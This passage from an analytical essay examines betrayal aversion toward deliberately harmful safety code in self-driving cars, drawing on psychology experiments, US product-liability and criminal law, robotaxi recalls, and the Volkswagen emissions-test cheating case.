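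This doesn't explain why anyone would think System B worse than System D, because nobody wanted the airbag to kill. The cars in Systems A, B and D all sometimes kill people they were supposed to keep safe, so betrayal aversion could count against all three. In another of the 2003 results, which has more to do with the people responsible, participants thought treason by a military officer was a greater betrayal than treason by an orchestra conductor, presumably because protecting the country is the officer's job. Designers of self-driving cars have a similar duty to people on the road, but System D's designer has that duty as much as System B's does.

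### What makes the aversion weaker

In *Safety First* (2011), Koehler and Gershoff tested whether emotion drives these choices. They ran five more experiments, with between 120 and 246 people in each according to Time's *Why People Reject Things That Keep Them Safe*. The aversion was weaker under these conditions:

- The airbag killed by failing to open, not by opening too hard.
- Participants saw pleasant pictures, such as a child eating watermelon.
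- Graphs showed them how large each risk was.
- They were choosing for somebody else.

In the fifth experiment, people who scored high on a test of intuitive thinking were the most likely to avoid the safer product. Graphs didn't completely remove people's reluctance to choose an airbag that might kill by its own force.

A Brazilian team repeated part of this work with 525 students. Caldeira, Albino and colleagues (2015), in *Influência da aversão à traição sobre o comportamento do consumidor* ("Influence of betrayal aversion on consumer behaviour"), added a control group that heard nothing about airbag failure. In their first experiment, 154 students rated their preference between the two cars on a seven-point scale. Compared with the control group, students who heard of a possible failure moved towards the more dangerous car by these amounts:

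| Extra 0.01 percent risk of death | Average shift towards the more dangerous car |
|---|---|
| The airbag opens with lethal force | 2.4 points |
| The steering column pushes the airbag into the driver | 1.7 points |
| The airbag fails to open | 1.6 points |

All three shifts were statistically significant, but the differences between them were not. Caldeira and colleagues therefore concluded that the type of failure made no significant difference, contrary to the American result. But the groups averaged fewer than 40 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and the largest shift was for the airbag that kills by its own force, as in the American study. Their second experiment, with 146 students, is harder to reconcile with the earlier work because the aversion was just as strong when students chose for a stranger as when they chose for themselves. Caldeira and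 colleagues suggest that this is because Brazilian culture is less individualistic, but they didn't test this explanation.

The basic aversion to the safer car has therefore appeared in two countries, while the evidence on what weakens it is less consistent.

### Vaccines and omission bias

A parent who refuses a vaccine because it might kill the child may be reacting to betrayal by the vaccine. Another possible explanation is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing.

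The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron devised the standard test. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* describes how participants imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine that gives complete protection but has side effects that kill some children. They then say whether they would vaccinate their own child if the side effects killed 0 in 10,000, then 1, and so on up to 10. Someone concerned only with the child's survival should accept any figure below 10. Many people refuse at lower figures, and a parent who refuses at 5 doubles the child's risk of death. The paper found no evidence that this bias also affects how people perceive and remember information about vaccines.

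Omission bias concerns what the person choosing does, whereas betrayal aversion concerns harm done by a trusted person or product. Both could explain why a parent refuses a vaccine, because the parent would be acting and the vaccine would be doing the harm. Omission bias about the chooser's own actions can't easily explain the airbag choice, since picking either car is an action. The 2011 experiments suggest that people may still mind an airbag's "action" more than its "omission", but that concerns how the device causes the death rather than what the chooser does.

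Omission bias and betrayal aversion could push a regulator in opposite directions once System B is in use. Before the launch, both favour refusal, since approving System B means acting and refusing it means leaving human drivers on the road. After the launch, the regulator has to act to withdraw the cars, so omission bias favours leaving them in use, while betrayal aversion still favours withdrawing them. Omission bias would also make a regulator reluctant to approve System A, which has no inserted code.

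*Calculated Deaths* (2025), a blog post, describes a related reaction to self-driving cars. To the writer, a death seems worse if an algorithm decided who would be hit than if a panicking driver swerved without thinking. The writer also thinks that programming the car to choose at random wouldn't help, but isn't sure why. This is one person's intuition about unavoidable crashes, not evidence of public opinion. If others share it, though, System B's random selection of victims would do little to make the routine more acceptable.

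### Trusting a person or trusting an urn

Economists have used money to compare risks from people more directly with equal risks from chance. For *Trust, risk and betrayal* (2004), Bohnet and Zeckhauser recruited 145 people in the Boston area. A decision maker could take a certain $10 or gamble. A good outcome gave the decision maker and an anonymous partner $15 each, while a bad one gave the decision maker $8 and the partner $22. In one version, the partner chose the outcome and so could earn more by betraying the decision maker. In another, a draw from an urn decided the outcome, with the same payments to both. A third version used the urn but had no partner.

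Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each decision maker for a minimum acceptable probability, the lowest chance of the good outcome at which they would gamble. If the real chance was at least that high, they gambled, and otherwise they got $10. Decision makers did not know the real chance and their answers could not change it, so they had no reason to misstate their preference. Compared with the $10, the gamble could lose them $2 or gain them $5, so someone who cared only about their own average winnings would set the minimum at 2 in 7, or about 29 percent.

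| Who or what decides | Average minimum chance of the good outcome |
|---|---|
| The partner | 54% |
| The urn, with a partner who also gets paid | 32% |
| The urn, with no partner | 37% |

The gap of 22 percentage points between the first two rows is large for such small amounts of money. If each dollar is worth the same to people, demanding a 54 percent chance of the good outcome makes sense only if the bad outcome feels like getting $4.13 instead of $8. The same calculation for the urn with a partner gives $7.65. A bad outcome therefore seems to feel about $3.50 worse to the decision maker when the partner chose it than when it came from an urn. This figure is rough because it treats the average answer as one person's answer.

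Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, in *Betrayal Aversion*, repeated the comparison in six countries and found that people were generally less willing to take a risk when it came from another person. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* puts the gap at 10 to 20 percent in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil, and 30 to 40 percent in Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates.

### Doubts about the trust experiments

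Bohnet and Zeckhauser recognized that betrayal might not be the reason for the gap. People may dislike giving up control, find it tiring to judge a stranger's character, or feel uncomfortable putting somebody in a position to cheat. Bohnet and Zeckhauser preferred betrayal as the explanation partly because employers in other experiments paid to punish workers who had taken advantage of them, which a dislike of losing control wouldn't explain.

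Later critics raised the problem of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a shortfall from what one expected more strongly than an equal gain. If people expected different odds from a partner than from an urn, the same $8 could feel like a different loss in each version. *What you don’t know won’t hurt you* tried to avoid this problem by holding the probability of betrayal fixed and varying whether people could find out that their own partner had betrayed them. It still found a substantial effect.

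Aimone and colleagues took another approach. They had 56 students play both versions, with odds in each that came from the same group of partners. On average, the students demanded a 53.5 percent chance from a partner and 49.4 percent from a random device. That gap of about 4 points hides large differences between people:

| Group | Share of students | Extra chance demanded from a partner |
|---|---|---|
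| Averse to betrayal | 44.6% | 24.0 points |
| No difference | 23.2% | 0 |
| The reverse | 32.1% | −20.6 points |

Some of these differences may be noise, because a student who answered slightly carelessly would fall into the first or last group regardless of how they felt about betrayal. But if the groups are real, an average is little help in predicting how any one person will react to a risk from somebody else.

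Other researchers have found no aversion to betrayal, or the opposite. In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (2012), participants with a 46 percent chance of getting their money back were more willing to take the risk with a person than in a lottery. Fetchenhauer and Dunning also mention there a 2007 study by Hong and Bohnet that only partly reproduced the original result. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* reports no sign of betrayal aversion in two laboratory studies with 841 participants in total. Participants were again more willing to risk money on a person. One explanation is that people feel uneasy about signalling distrust, even towards a stranger they don't expect to be honest.

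It is therefore doubtful that people generally demand better odds from strangers than from chance. The airbag results may still hold, because people don't worry about giving offense when they choose an airbag. A passenger who refuses to ride in a System B car is also unlikely to worry about offending its designer.

### What the other player can intend

The trust experiment closest to the comparison between Systems B and D is Butler and Miller's *Social Risk and the Dimensionality of Intentions* (2015). Most earlier experiments removed intention by replacing the person with a random device, which also removed the person's ability to act. Butler and Miller separated intention into acting, foreseeing the result, and wanting a particular result. They used Bohnet and Zeckhauser's payments, in euros, with 158 students in Milan. In three of the four versions, the outcome depended on which of 17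 cells somebody or something picked, each containing either the good or the bad outcome.

| The other player's part | Acts | Foresees | Wants | Average minimum chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the outcome directly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 54% |
| Knows the stakes but picks a cell blindly | Yes | No | Yes | 37% |
| Picks a cell without knowing there is a game | Yes | No | No | 50% |
| Knows the stakes while a random device picks | No | No | Yes | 47% |

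Participants were far more willing to gamble on a player who had a selfish preference but could not see how to act on it, whereas a simple dislike of leaving decisions to somebody else should make the first three figures similar. They even preferred this player to the random device. Butler and Miller had predicted the opposite, yet the p-value they give for this difference, 0.033, comes from a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test would roughly double it, so this surprising result needs repeating. The gap between the first two rows is much better supported.

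Butler and Miller didn't run the version most like System D, in which the other player acts and foresees the result but has no preference between the outcomes. Comparing that version with the first row would have come close to testing whether wanting the bad outcome matters in itself.

Even the player in the first row is a poor match for the malicious designer, and is more like the indifferent designer who copied unsafe code. A player who takes €22 and leaves the other with €8 probably wants the money, and the other person's loss is a side effect. Butler and Miller acknowledge this, but cite Knobe's finding that people tend to call such side effects intentional anyway.

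None of these experiments varies a designer's intention while keeping the number of deaths the same. The airbag and vaccine experiments involve deaths but no ill will, and the trust games involve selfishness but only small sums of money.

### Whether people are making a mistake

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that people who choose the more dangerous car are misapplying a sensible rule. The rule, to punish betrayals of trust and never reward them, works well for babysitters and security guards. But an airbag can't betray anybody, and it is worth having if it lowers the total risk. Sunstein sees a similar mistake in the hostility towards companies that weigh lives against costs before deciding on a safety measure.

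*The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) traces many moral judgements to outrage. In certain personal-injury cases, the outrage ratings of one group of six people predict those of other groups well. This is good evidence that such reactions aren't random, but it doesn't show that they are correct, because people can share a mistake.

The pleasant pictures are the best evidence for Sunstein's view of the airbag choice. A picture of a child eating watermelon provides no information about an airbag and doesn't change anybody's rights, so it shouldn't affect which car is better. The graphs' effect also suggests that some people would change their minds if they understood the risks more clearly. The finding that people choose more safely for others is weaker evidence, partly because the Brazilian experiment didn't reproduce it. People may also think less about what a stranger would want.

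Koehler and Gershoff disagree with Sunstein's interpretation of their results. They argue that an airbag that kills its owner causes harm beyond the death itself. The victim's family may stop trusting car makers and safety agencies, and other people may feel less secure. In one of their 2003 experiments, people's negative emotions about an exploding airbag were associated with a sense that the social order was breaking down. Koehler and Gershoff accept that it would be unreasonable to avoid betrayal whatever the sacrifice, but they don't think it is obviously a mistake to sacrifice something to avoid it.

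That defence seems too weak to justify the airbag choice. In every 10,000 serious crashes, 99 more drivers die in the first car, and their families suffer too. A loss of trust would have to be extremely damaging to outweigh that.

Participants might instead have doubted the stated risks, since an airbag that sometimes kills may have other faults that its maker missed. The comparison between plain percentages shows that people understood the figures, but it doesn't show that they believed them. However, the risk of being killed by the airbag would have to be about 100 times the stated figure for the second car to be as dangerous as the first, and few people could have had a good reason to suspect an error that large.

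The same suspicion is more reasonable about System B. Its routine would have to kill 11 times as many people as stated, not 100 times as many, for the cars to be as dangerous as human drivers. Finding a deliberately lethal routine is also much stronger evidence of hidden danger than finding an airbag that opens too hard. So a person could be right to hesitate over System B even if the same feeling misled them about the airbag.

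A dislike of betrayal can also make betrayal rarer. Aimone and Houser (2011) found that groups containing betrayal-averse people reciprocated more. According to Aimone and colleagues' account of this research, when people could avoid finding out about betrayals, their partners betrayed them more often and trust collapsed. The suggested reason is that partners knew they would no longer hurt anyone's feelings. Although an airbag can't respond to disapproval, its manufacturer can. If the public refuses cars with hidden lethal code, companies have a stronger reason to look for such code before somebody else finds it. This is a good argument for disliking betrayal in general, although in a particular case the dislike may still lead to more deaths than it prevents.

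Experimental support for the idea that people are defending a right is harder to find. Butler and Miller's results show that people care about what another person is able to intend. One would expect this if people thought deliberate harm was a special wrong, but also if they merely found it more upsetting.

### An experiment on Systems B and D

A useful experiment would tell every participant the same death rate and change one thing at a time. Most of the comparisons it needs follow from the cases already described:

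| Comparison | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|
| System A and System D | Whether avoidable deaths seem worse |
| System D and a designer who keeps the bug because it kills | The effect of wanting deaths |
| That designer and System B's | The effect of writing the code instead of leaving it in |
| System B with its designer at large, and with the designer dead and every line checked | Fear of further harm |
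| Launching System B and withdrawing it | Omission bias |

For each version, researchers could ask participants for the highest death rate at which they would still choose the cars over human drivers. This is equivalent to Bohnet and Zeckhauser's minimum acceptable probability. Suppose people would accept System D at up to 8 deaths per billion miles but System B at only up to 5. They would then be treating the difference between the designers as equivalent to 3 deaths per billion miles, or 300 deaths a year for the fleet in the thought experiment. Ratings of how bad each system seems couldn't be compared with deaths this way.

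Participants should rate the designer and the cars separately. The researchers would also need to tell them whether System C is available. People strongly prefer to avoid causing harm when they can avoid it altogether, but when every option causes some harm, they become more willing to accept a larger harm for a larger benefit. If half the participants assume that somebody could delete the code, their answers won't show what they think of System B when nobody can delete it.

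Above all, the researchers should ask how many people each participant expects the cars to kill next year. Someone who has read that System B will kill 200 people may still expect 500. If participants who expect the same number of deaths from Systems B and D accept both equally, the others are probably reacting to a danger they think the stated rate leaves out. If participants who expect equal deaths still demand a lower death rate from System B, they are giving weight to the designer's intention itself. The experiment could measure that weight, but it couldn't show whether people are right to give it, because that is a moral question.

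## How law and safety standards treat a deliberate defect

In the United States, judges in product-liability cases and regulators who oversee recalls mostly look at what a product does and whether it could have been safer. Prosecutors also need to show what the designer wanted or knew. Judges and regulators would therefore treat the defects in Systems B and D similarly, but the designers could face very different criminal charges.

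### The alternative-design test

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and lawyers, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a product's design is defective if "a reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". The injured person must usually show that such an alternative was available. Henderson and Twerski, who helped draft this requirement, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* as the majority position in American courts.

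The test compares a product with a better version of itself. If a System A car kills someone, the family can't cite a better version, because nobody knows how to prevent the accident, so a claim under section 2(b) should fail. The family of someone killed by System B's routine can cite System C. A victim of System D's bug has an equally strong claim, because the company could have fixed the bug at no cost. The fact that human drivers kill six times as many people doesn't help the company in either case, because the test doesn't compare the car with a human driver.

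Entangling the routine with the steering software wouldn't help either, because Section 2(b) concerns which designs the seller could have adopted, and the designer could have left the routine out from the start.

System D's company might have a weaker defence than System B's. Under section 2(a), a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the seller is liable however careful it was. Lawyers usually apply this to an occasional faulty item from a production line, and treat a bug in every copy of a program as a design problem. But System D's bug departs from what the designer meant the cars to do, whereas System B's routine works as intended. If a court applied section 2(a) to the bug, System D's victims wouldn't need to prove that an alternative design existed.

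Under an older test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted this test in favour of weighing risks against benefits. System B would easily fail it, because nobody who orders a taxi expects it to contain code for killing people. The test is harder to apply to System A, because a passenger who has heard the cars are six times safer than human drivers might expect no deaths at all, or one sixth as many as human drivers cause.

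### Why a good record does not prevent a recall

Federal law requires car makers to recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. Koopman and Widen explain in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, normally applies this standard to one feature at a time. It would have to expand that approach dramatically to ban a whole vehicle because of its overall crash rate. Under its usual approach, a good overall rate doesn't excuse a dangerous feature.

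Waymo's robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the company issued at least four recalls between December 2025 and November 2026:

| Date | Fault | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Setting off again while a school bus was still stopped | 3,067 |
| June 2026 | Entering closed construction zones on freeways | Almost 4,000 |
| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
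| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the first fault, in which a car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on before the bus turned off its flashing lights or folded away its stop arm. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes a statement by Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, announcing the recall. Peña also said in the statement that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, and that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

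The software update may not have worked. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is looking into further school-bus incidents in Austin, Texas, including two in January 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (ABC13 Houston, 2026) reports that the June recall followed several cases in San Francisco and Phoenix. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the November recalls came days after California barred the cars from its freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the figure of 4,488, although *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls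 covering its robotaxis* (The Machine Record) cites a report of 3,871. California complained that three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and that another had tried to get past a Highway Patrol car that was slowing traffic.

Waymo reported no collisions connected with the school-bus or closed-lane faults. If faults that have apparently hurt nobody can lead to a recall, so can a routine that kills 100 people a year.

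Regulators also recall features that engineers put in on purpose. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars whose driver-assistance software was designed to let them roll slowly through some stop signs. Tesla knew of no crashes the feature had caused.

Someone who judges safety by aggregate statistics can accept most of this. A software recall usually leads to an update, and the cars stay on the road. The update removes the bug from System D and changes nothing else, so the recall and the overall death rate are both reasons to make the change. The two can conflict only when a regulator takes cars off the road, as California did on freeways.

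*Regulating Robotaxis*, a 2026 article in the *Southern California Law Review*, helps explain why recalls matter so much. NHTSA finds it easier to investigate and recall vehicles than to write new rules, and American manufacturers certify their own compliance with safety standards, whereas European regulators check vehicles before sale. California has written special rules for robotaxis, while Arizona applies its existing rules for ride-hailing. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Regulators therefore have several ways to respond to a fault they can see, but a hidden routine that looks like an occasional accident could escape their attention for a long time.

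### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Criminal lawyers need to know what was in the designer's mind. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states drew on when they rewrote their criminal laws, grades culpability in four steps:

| Grade | State of mind about a death | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious aim is to kill | System B's designer, if malicious |
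| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that their conduct will kill | Someone who writes lethal code for another reason |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | System D's designer |
| Negligence | The person should have noticed such a risk but didn't | A designer who carelessly misses a lethal bug |

Under the Code, a killing is murder if the killer acted purposely, knowingly, or recklessly with extreme indifference to human life. Other reckless killings are manslaughter.

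The definition of knowledge seems too broad. System A's company is practically certain that its cars will kill people, but so are the operators of any large railway and the makers of any popular car. If this knowledge were enough to make them murderers, hardly anyone could run a large business without becoming one.

The legal scholar Kenneth Simons compares two cases in "Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed" (2012). A construction company may know from experience that some workers will die building a skyscraper, however careful the company is. A driver who ploughs through a crowd to save time also knows that people will die. Courts treat the driver, but not the company, as a knowing killer. The company has only statistical knowledge, which comes from adding up many small risks over a long project, while the driver has individualized knowledge, because a single act will almost certainly kill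 someone in a particular place.

Simons thinks the distinction is broadly justified, although it needs care. If each small risk is reasonable, taking more of them doesn't make anyone's conduct worse. For example, a careful taxi firm with one car may go decades without killing anyone, while an equally careful firm with 10,000 cars will kill people regularly, but the larger firm's managers haven't behaved any worse. Courts have drawn a similar line in civil cases. The Restatement's definition of intentional harm covers people who are substantially certain of causing harm, but its commentary limits this to harm to a particular victim or a small group in one area.

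This protects System A's company. It gives System D's designer much less protection, because spreading an unreasonable risk over many miles doesn't make it reasonable. A prosecutor would probably allege recklessness, and a jury that found extreme indifference to human life could convict the designer of murder.

In practice, prosecutors have rarely won convictions against car makers over deaths caused by defects. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, but a jury acquitted the company in 1980. General Motors (GM) sold cars with a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. Some of its employees knew about the problem for years, and a better part would have cost about a dollar. GM paid $900 million in 2015 to settle a federal criminal case over concealing the defect. A compensation fund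 accepted claims for 124 deaths, but no employee faced charges over the deaths.

System B's malicious designer couldn't rely on Simons's distinction, because the Code's definition of purpose doesn't depend on probability. Someone who shoots at a distant stranger, hoping to kill, commits murder if the stranger dies, even if the shot was very unlikely to hit. The designer wanted the routine to kill people, so it doesn't matter that the risk on each trip was tiny or that the victims were strangers.

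Each time the routine runs, it is almost certain to kill the person in front of the car. The deaths don't come from adding up small, reasonable risks, though a designer who wrote the routine for money might claim to have had only statistical knowledge of them. The designer resembles someone who buries a landmine in a public path. That person also doesn't know who will step on it or when, but any court would treat them as a killer.

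### Juries and companies that put a price on lives

Jurors may be less forgiving of statistical knowledge than Simons is. In 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer at GM, estimated how much the company should spend to prevent deaths from fuel fires. He valued each life at $200,000 and arrived at about $2.20 per new car. His memo later featured in the case of six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs said GM could have moved the fuel tank to safety for $8.59 per car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded them $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the judge later cut to about $1.1 billion.

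Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* describes a similar award of $250 million against Chrysler after a six-year-old was thrown from a minivan and died. A better door latch would have cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for new tooling. An appeals court later overturned the award.

In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) argues that GM's real mistake was to set the value of a life too low. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people collectively pay to prevent one expected death. When the Malibu case went to trial, the typical estimate was $7 million, which would have made moving the tank worth about $77 per car. Using that estimate would therefore have led GM to make the safer car.

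Viscusi tested whether jurors would be more lenient toward a company that had done a better cost-benefit analysis. He gave almost 700 jury-eligible people one version each of a case about a car maker, and asked whether they would award punitive damages and how much. In every version reported below, the company could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million, or $4 million per life, but chose not to.

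| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Compared costs with lives valued at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Compared costs with lives valued at $3 million, as regulators did | No lower | $10 million |
| Ignored an analysis by one of its engineers | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained that similar analyses had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

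When the company put a higher value on life, people gave a larger award, perhaps because they felt they had to exceed the company's figure to teach it a lesson. In the first version, the company also pointed out that its car had one of the best safety records in its class, and 85 percent still wanted to punish it. The experiment doesn't show whether the good record helped the company, since no version left it out while keeping everything else the same.

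Viscusi thinks these reactions are counterproductive because they discourage companies from studying risks. He proposes barring plaintiffs from using a company's analysis against it if the analysis follows government methods and finds that a safety measure isn't worth its cost. This seems a sensible way to encourage honest analysis. But the mock jurors may have had a better case than the experiment suggests. By 2015 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $9.1 million, and even after adjusting for inflation, a design change that saved lives for $4 million each would have been worth making.

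The designers of System B and System D could not use Viscusi's defence of companies that weigh lives against costs, because leaving out the routine or fixing the bug would have cost nothing.

### What Koopman and Widen add to a good average

Phil Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that a lower death rate than human drivers' is necessary for a self-driving car but not sufficient. They propose six requirements, which System B mostly fails:

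| Requirement | System B |
|---|---|
| Less harm than human drivers in comparable conditions | Passes |
| No transfer of risk to vulnerable people | Passes only if no such group is in more danger than before |
| Almost no negligent driving | Fails, since running someone over on purpose is worse than negligence |
| Following the industry's safety standards | Fails, since these require companies to find and control hazards |
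| No unreasonable risk from any particular behaviour | Fails |
| Attention to ethics and fairness, including openness | Fails while the routine is secret |

System D fails for mostly the same reasons. System A could pass every requirement, although its low death rate alone doesn't guarantee this.

The first requirement is hard to check because death rates vary with the road, the car and the weather. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times the death rate per mile of the safest. Average human drivers also have older cars and drive in worse weather than a new fleet might. Koopman and Widen warn of a "risk subsidy," in which one safety feature hides the harm done by another. For example, a fleet might have 10 percent fewer deaths than ordinary traffic entirely because of automatic emergency braking, while its self-driving software made the same cars slightly more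 dangerous. System B is an extreme case, because its good driving hides the deaths caused by the routine.

The ban on transferring risk concerns who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine cars that halve road deaths, but every person they kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though it would save 900 lives overall. A 2020 European Commission report recommended that no category of road user should face more danger than before.

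The rule against negligence holds the software to the standards courts apply to human drivers. If a person would be negligent for running a red light and killing a pedestrian, the software should be considered negligent too, with the manufacturer responsible. Courts don't excuse a drunk driver because of 40 years of careful driving. As Koopman and Widen put it, someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A good record might reduce the sentence, but it doesn't change the person's guilt.

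Much of the case for these requirements rests on predictions about what the public will accept, and such predictions don't show that the public would be right. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman openly predicts that people will judge each crash by whether they think they could have avoided it. He discusses a 2023 crash in San Francisco in which another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove off again with her trapped underneath. Koopman thinks people would find driving off the hardest mistake to forgive, because no reasonable human driver would have done it. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

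Koopman also imagines robotaxis that cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 40, with all 40 looking like deliberate killings. This is close to System B, except that the cars only appear to have a malicious driver. He suspects that the public might reject them but allows that the benefit might be large enough to justify them. If there really were no malice and nobody could prevent the 40 deaths, it would be very hard to defend rejecting the cars because of how those deaths looked, since 39,960 more people would die each year.

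The main argument against stricter requirements is that people die while companies try to meet them. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made it in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. They compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 percent safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Over several decades, waiting never saved lives in their scenarios, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. This is partly because cars already on the road can keep improving.

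The reply is strong against a demand that cars be nearly perfect, and against a strict ban on transferring risk. If a city delayed System A for a year to protect a group that would suffer five extra deaths, 1,000 more people would die overall. But the reply is weak against a rule that forbids lethal routines, because companies can obey that rule without any delay. Koopman and Widen make the related point that allowing a car on the road before it is perfect doesn't mean accepting patterns of crashes that a company could prevent now at reasonable cost.

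Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim to make roads safer overall and to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The second standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes drivers who are drunk or asleep.

### How Volkswagen cheated the emissions test

The best-known case of deliberately harmful code in cars involved pollution rather than crashes. In the mid-2000s, Volkswagen wanted to sell more diesel cars in the United States, where the limit on nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile, much stricter than in Europe. These gases form fine particles and ozone, which slightly raise the risk of death for large numbers of people. Volkswagen later admitted in court that its engineers realised they couldn't build a diesel engine that met the limit and also appealed to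 enough customers. They wrote software to cheat the test instead.

Official emissions tests took place indoors, with the car on rollers following a fixed schedule of speeds. The software detected these tests from the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel. It ran the pollution controls properly during a test but weakened them on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that emissions on the road rose to between 10 and 40 times the legal limit.

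In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem almost by accident when they measured the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met it. When regulators asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and issued a software recall that didn't solve the problem. Some employees used the update to make the cars better at recognising tests. The company admitted the cheating to regulators in September 2015, after they threatened not to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software, including nearly 600,000 in the United States.

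Nobody can identify the people who died from this pollution, so researchers estimate the number from models of air quality and health. Steven Barrett of MIT and colleagues estimated in 2015 that excess emissions from Volkswagen's main diesel models in the United States between 2008 and 2015 would cause about 59 early deaths (plausible range 10 to 150). Guillaume Chossière and colleagues estimated in 2017 that excess emissions from cars sold in Germany over the same period would cause about 1,200 early deaths across Europe, 500 of them in Germany. Both studies compared the cars with identical ones that obeyed the limits, much as counting the deaths from System B's routine requires a comparison with System C.

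In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly to buy back or repair cars and compensate their owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and using false statements to import cars, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. German prosecutors fined it €1 billion in 2018. By 2026 the affair had cost the company more than €30 billion.

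Courts also convicted several people. American courts sentenced the engineer James Liang to 40 months in prison and the manager Oliver Schmidt to seven years. In 2023 a Munich court gave Rupert Stadler, a former chief executive of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, a suspended sentence for fraud. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sent two of them to prison, one for four and a half years. Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive when the scandal became public, went on trial in 2024 and denied wrongdoing, but the court soon halted the trial because of his health.

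None of these convictions was for killing anyone. Volkswagen intended to pass the tests and sell cars, and its plan would have worked just as well if the extra pollution had been harmless. The code its engineers inserted caused harm, but that wasn't its purpose, so they are more like someone who copies unsafe code to finish work early than like System B's malicious designer. Their knowledge of any deaths was also statistical at most, so a murder charge would have faced the difficulty Simons describes, although they had no good justification for the risk.

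### The larger toll from other diesels

Other carmakers' diesels, like Volkswagen's, polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that commissioned the West Virginia tests, found that new diesel cars from several makers emitted on average about seven times the European limit in real driving. Many passed the official test because it was gentle and predictable. Some reduced their pollution controls in cool weather, which manufacturers said protected the engine. In 2022 the European Union's highest court interpreted the legal exception for engine protection narrowly, ruling that such software was generally illegal if it operated for most of the year.

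These estimates cover different vehicles and periods:

| Source of excess nitrogen oxides | Estimated early deaths |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen diesels in the United States, 2008 to 2015 | 59 |
| Volkswagen diesels sold in Germany, 2008 to 2015 | 1,200 |
| Diesel cars from ten manufacturers in Europe | 2,700 a year |
| All diesel vehicles in 11 major markets, including lorries and buses, 2015 | 38,000 |

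The third figure comes from a 2018 study by Chossière and colleagues, and the last from a 2017 study by Susan Anenberg and colleagues in *Nature*. Both figures include deaths from Volkswagen's cars. The affected Volkswagen cars sold in Germany caused about 150 deaths a year, and the company sold roughly three times as many across Europe, which suggests roughly 500 deaths a year from its cars in Europe. Other manufacturers' cars therefore probably caused most of the deaths from excess diesel pollution in Europe.

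Some of those manufacturers paid penalties too. Daimler, for example, agreed in 2020 to settle with American authorities for about $1.5 billion. But Volkswagen became the symbol of the scandal because it had plainly set out to deceive regulators, not because its cars did the most damage.

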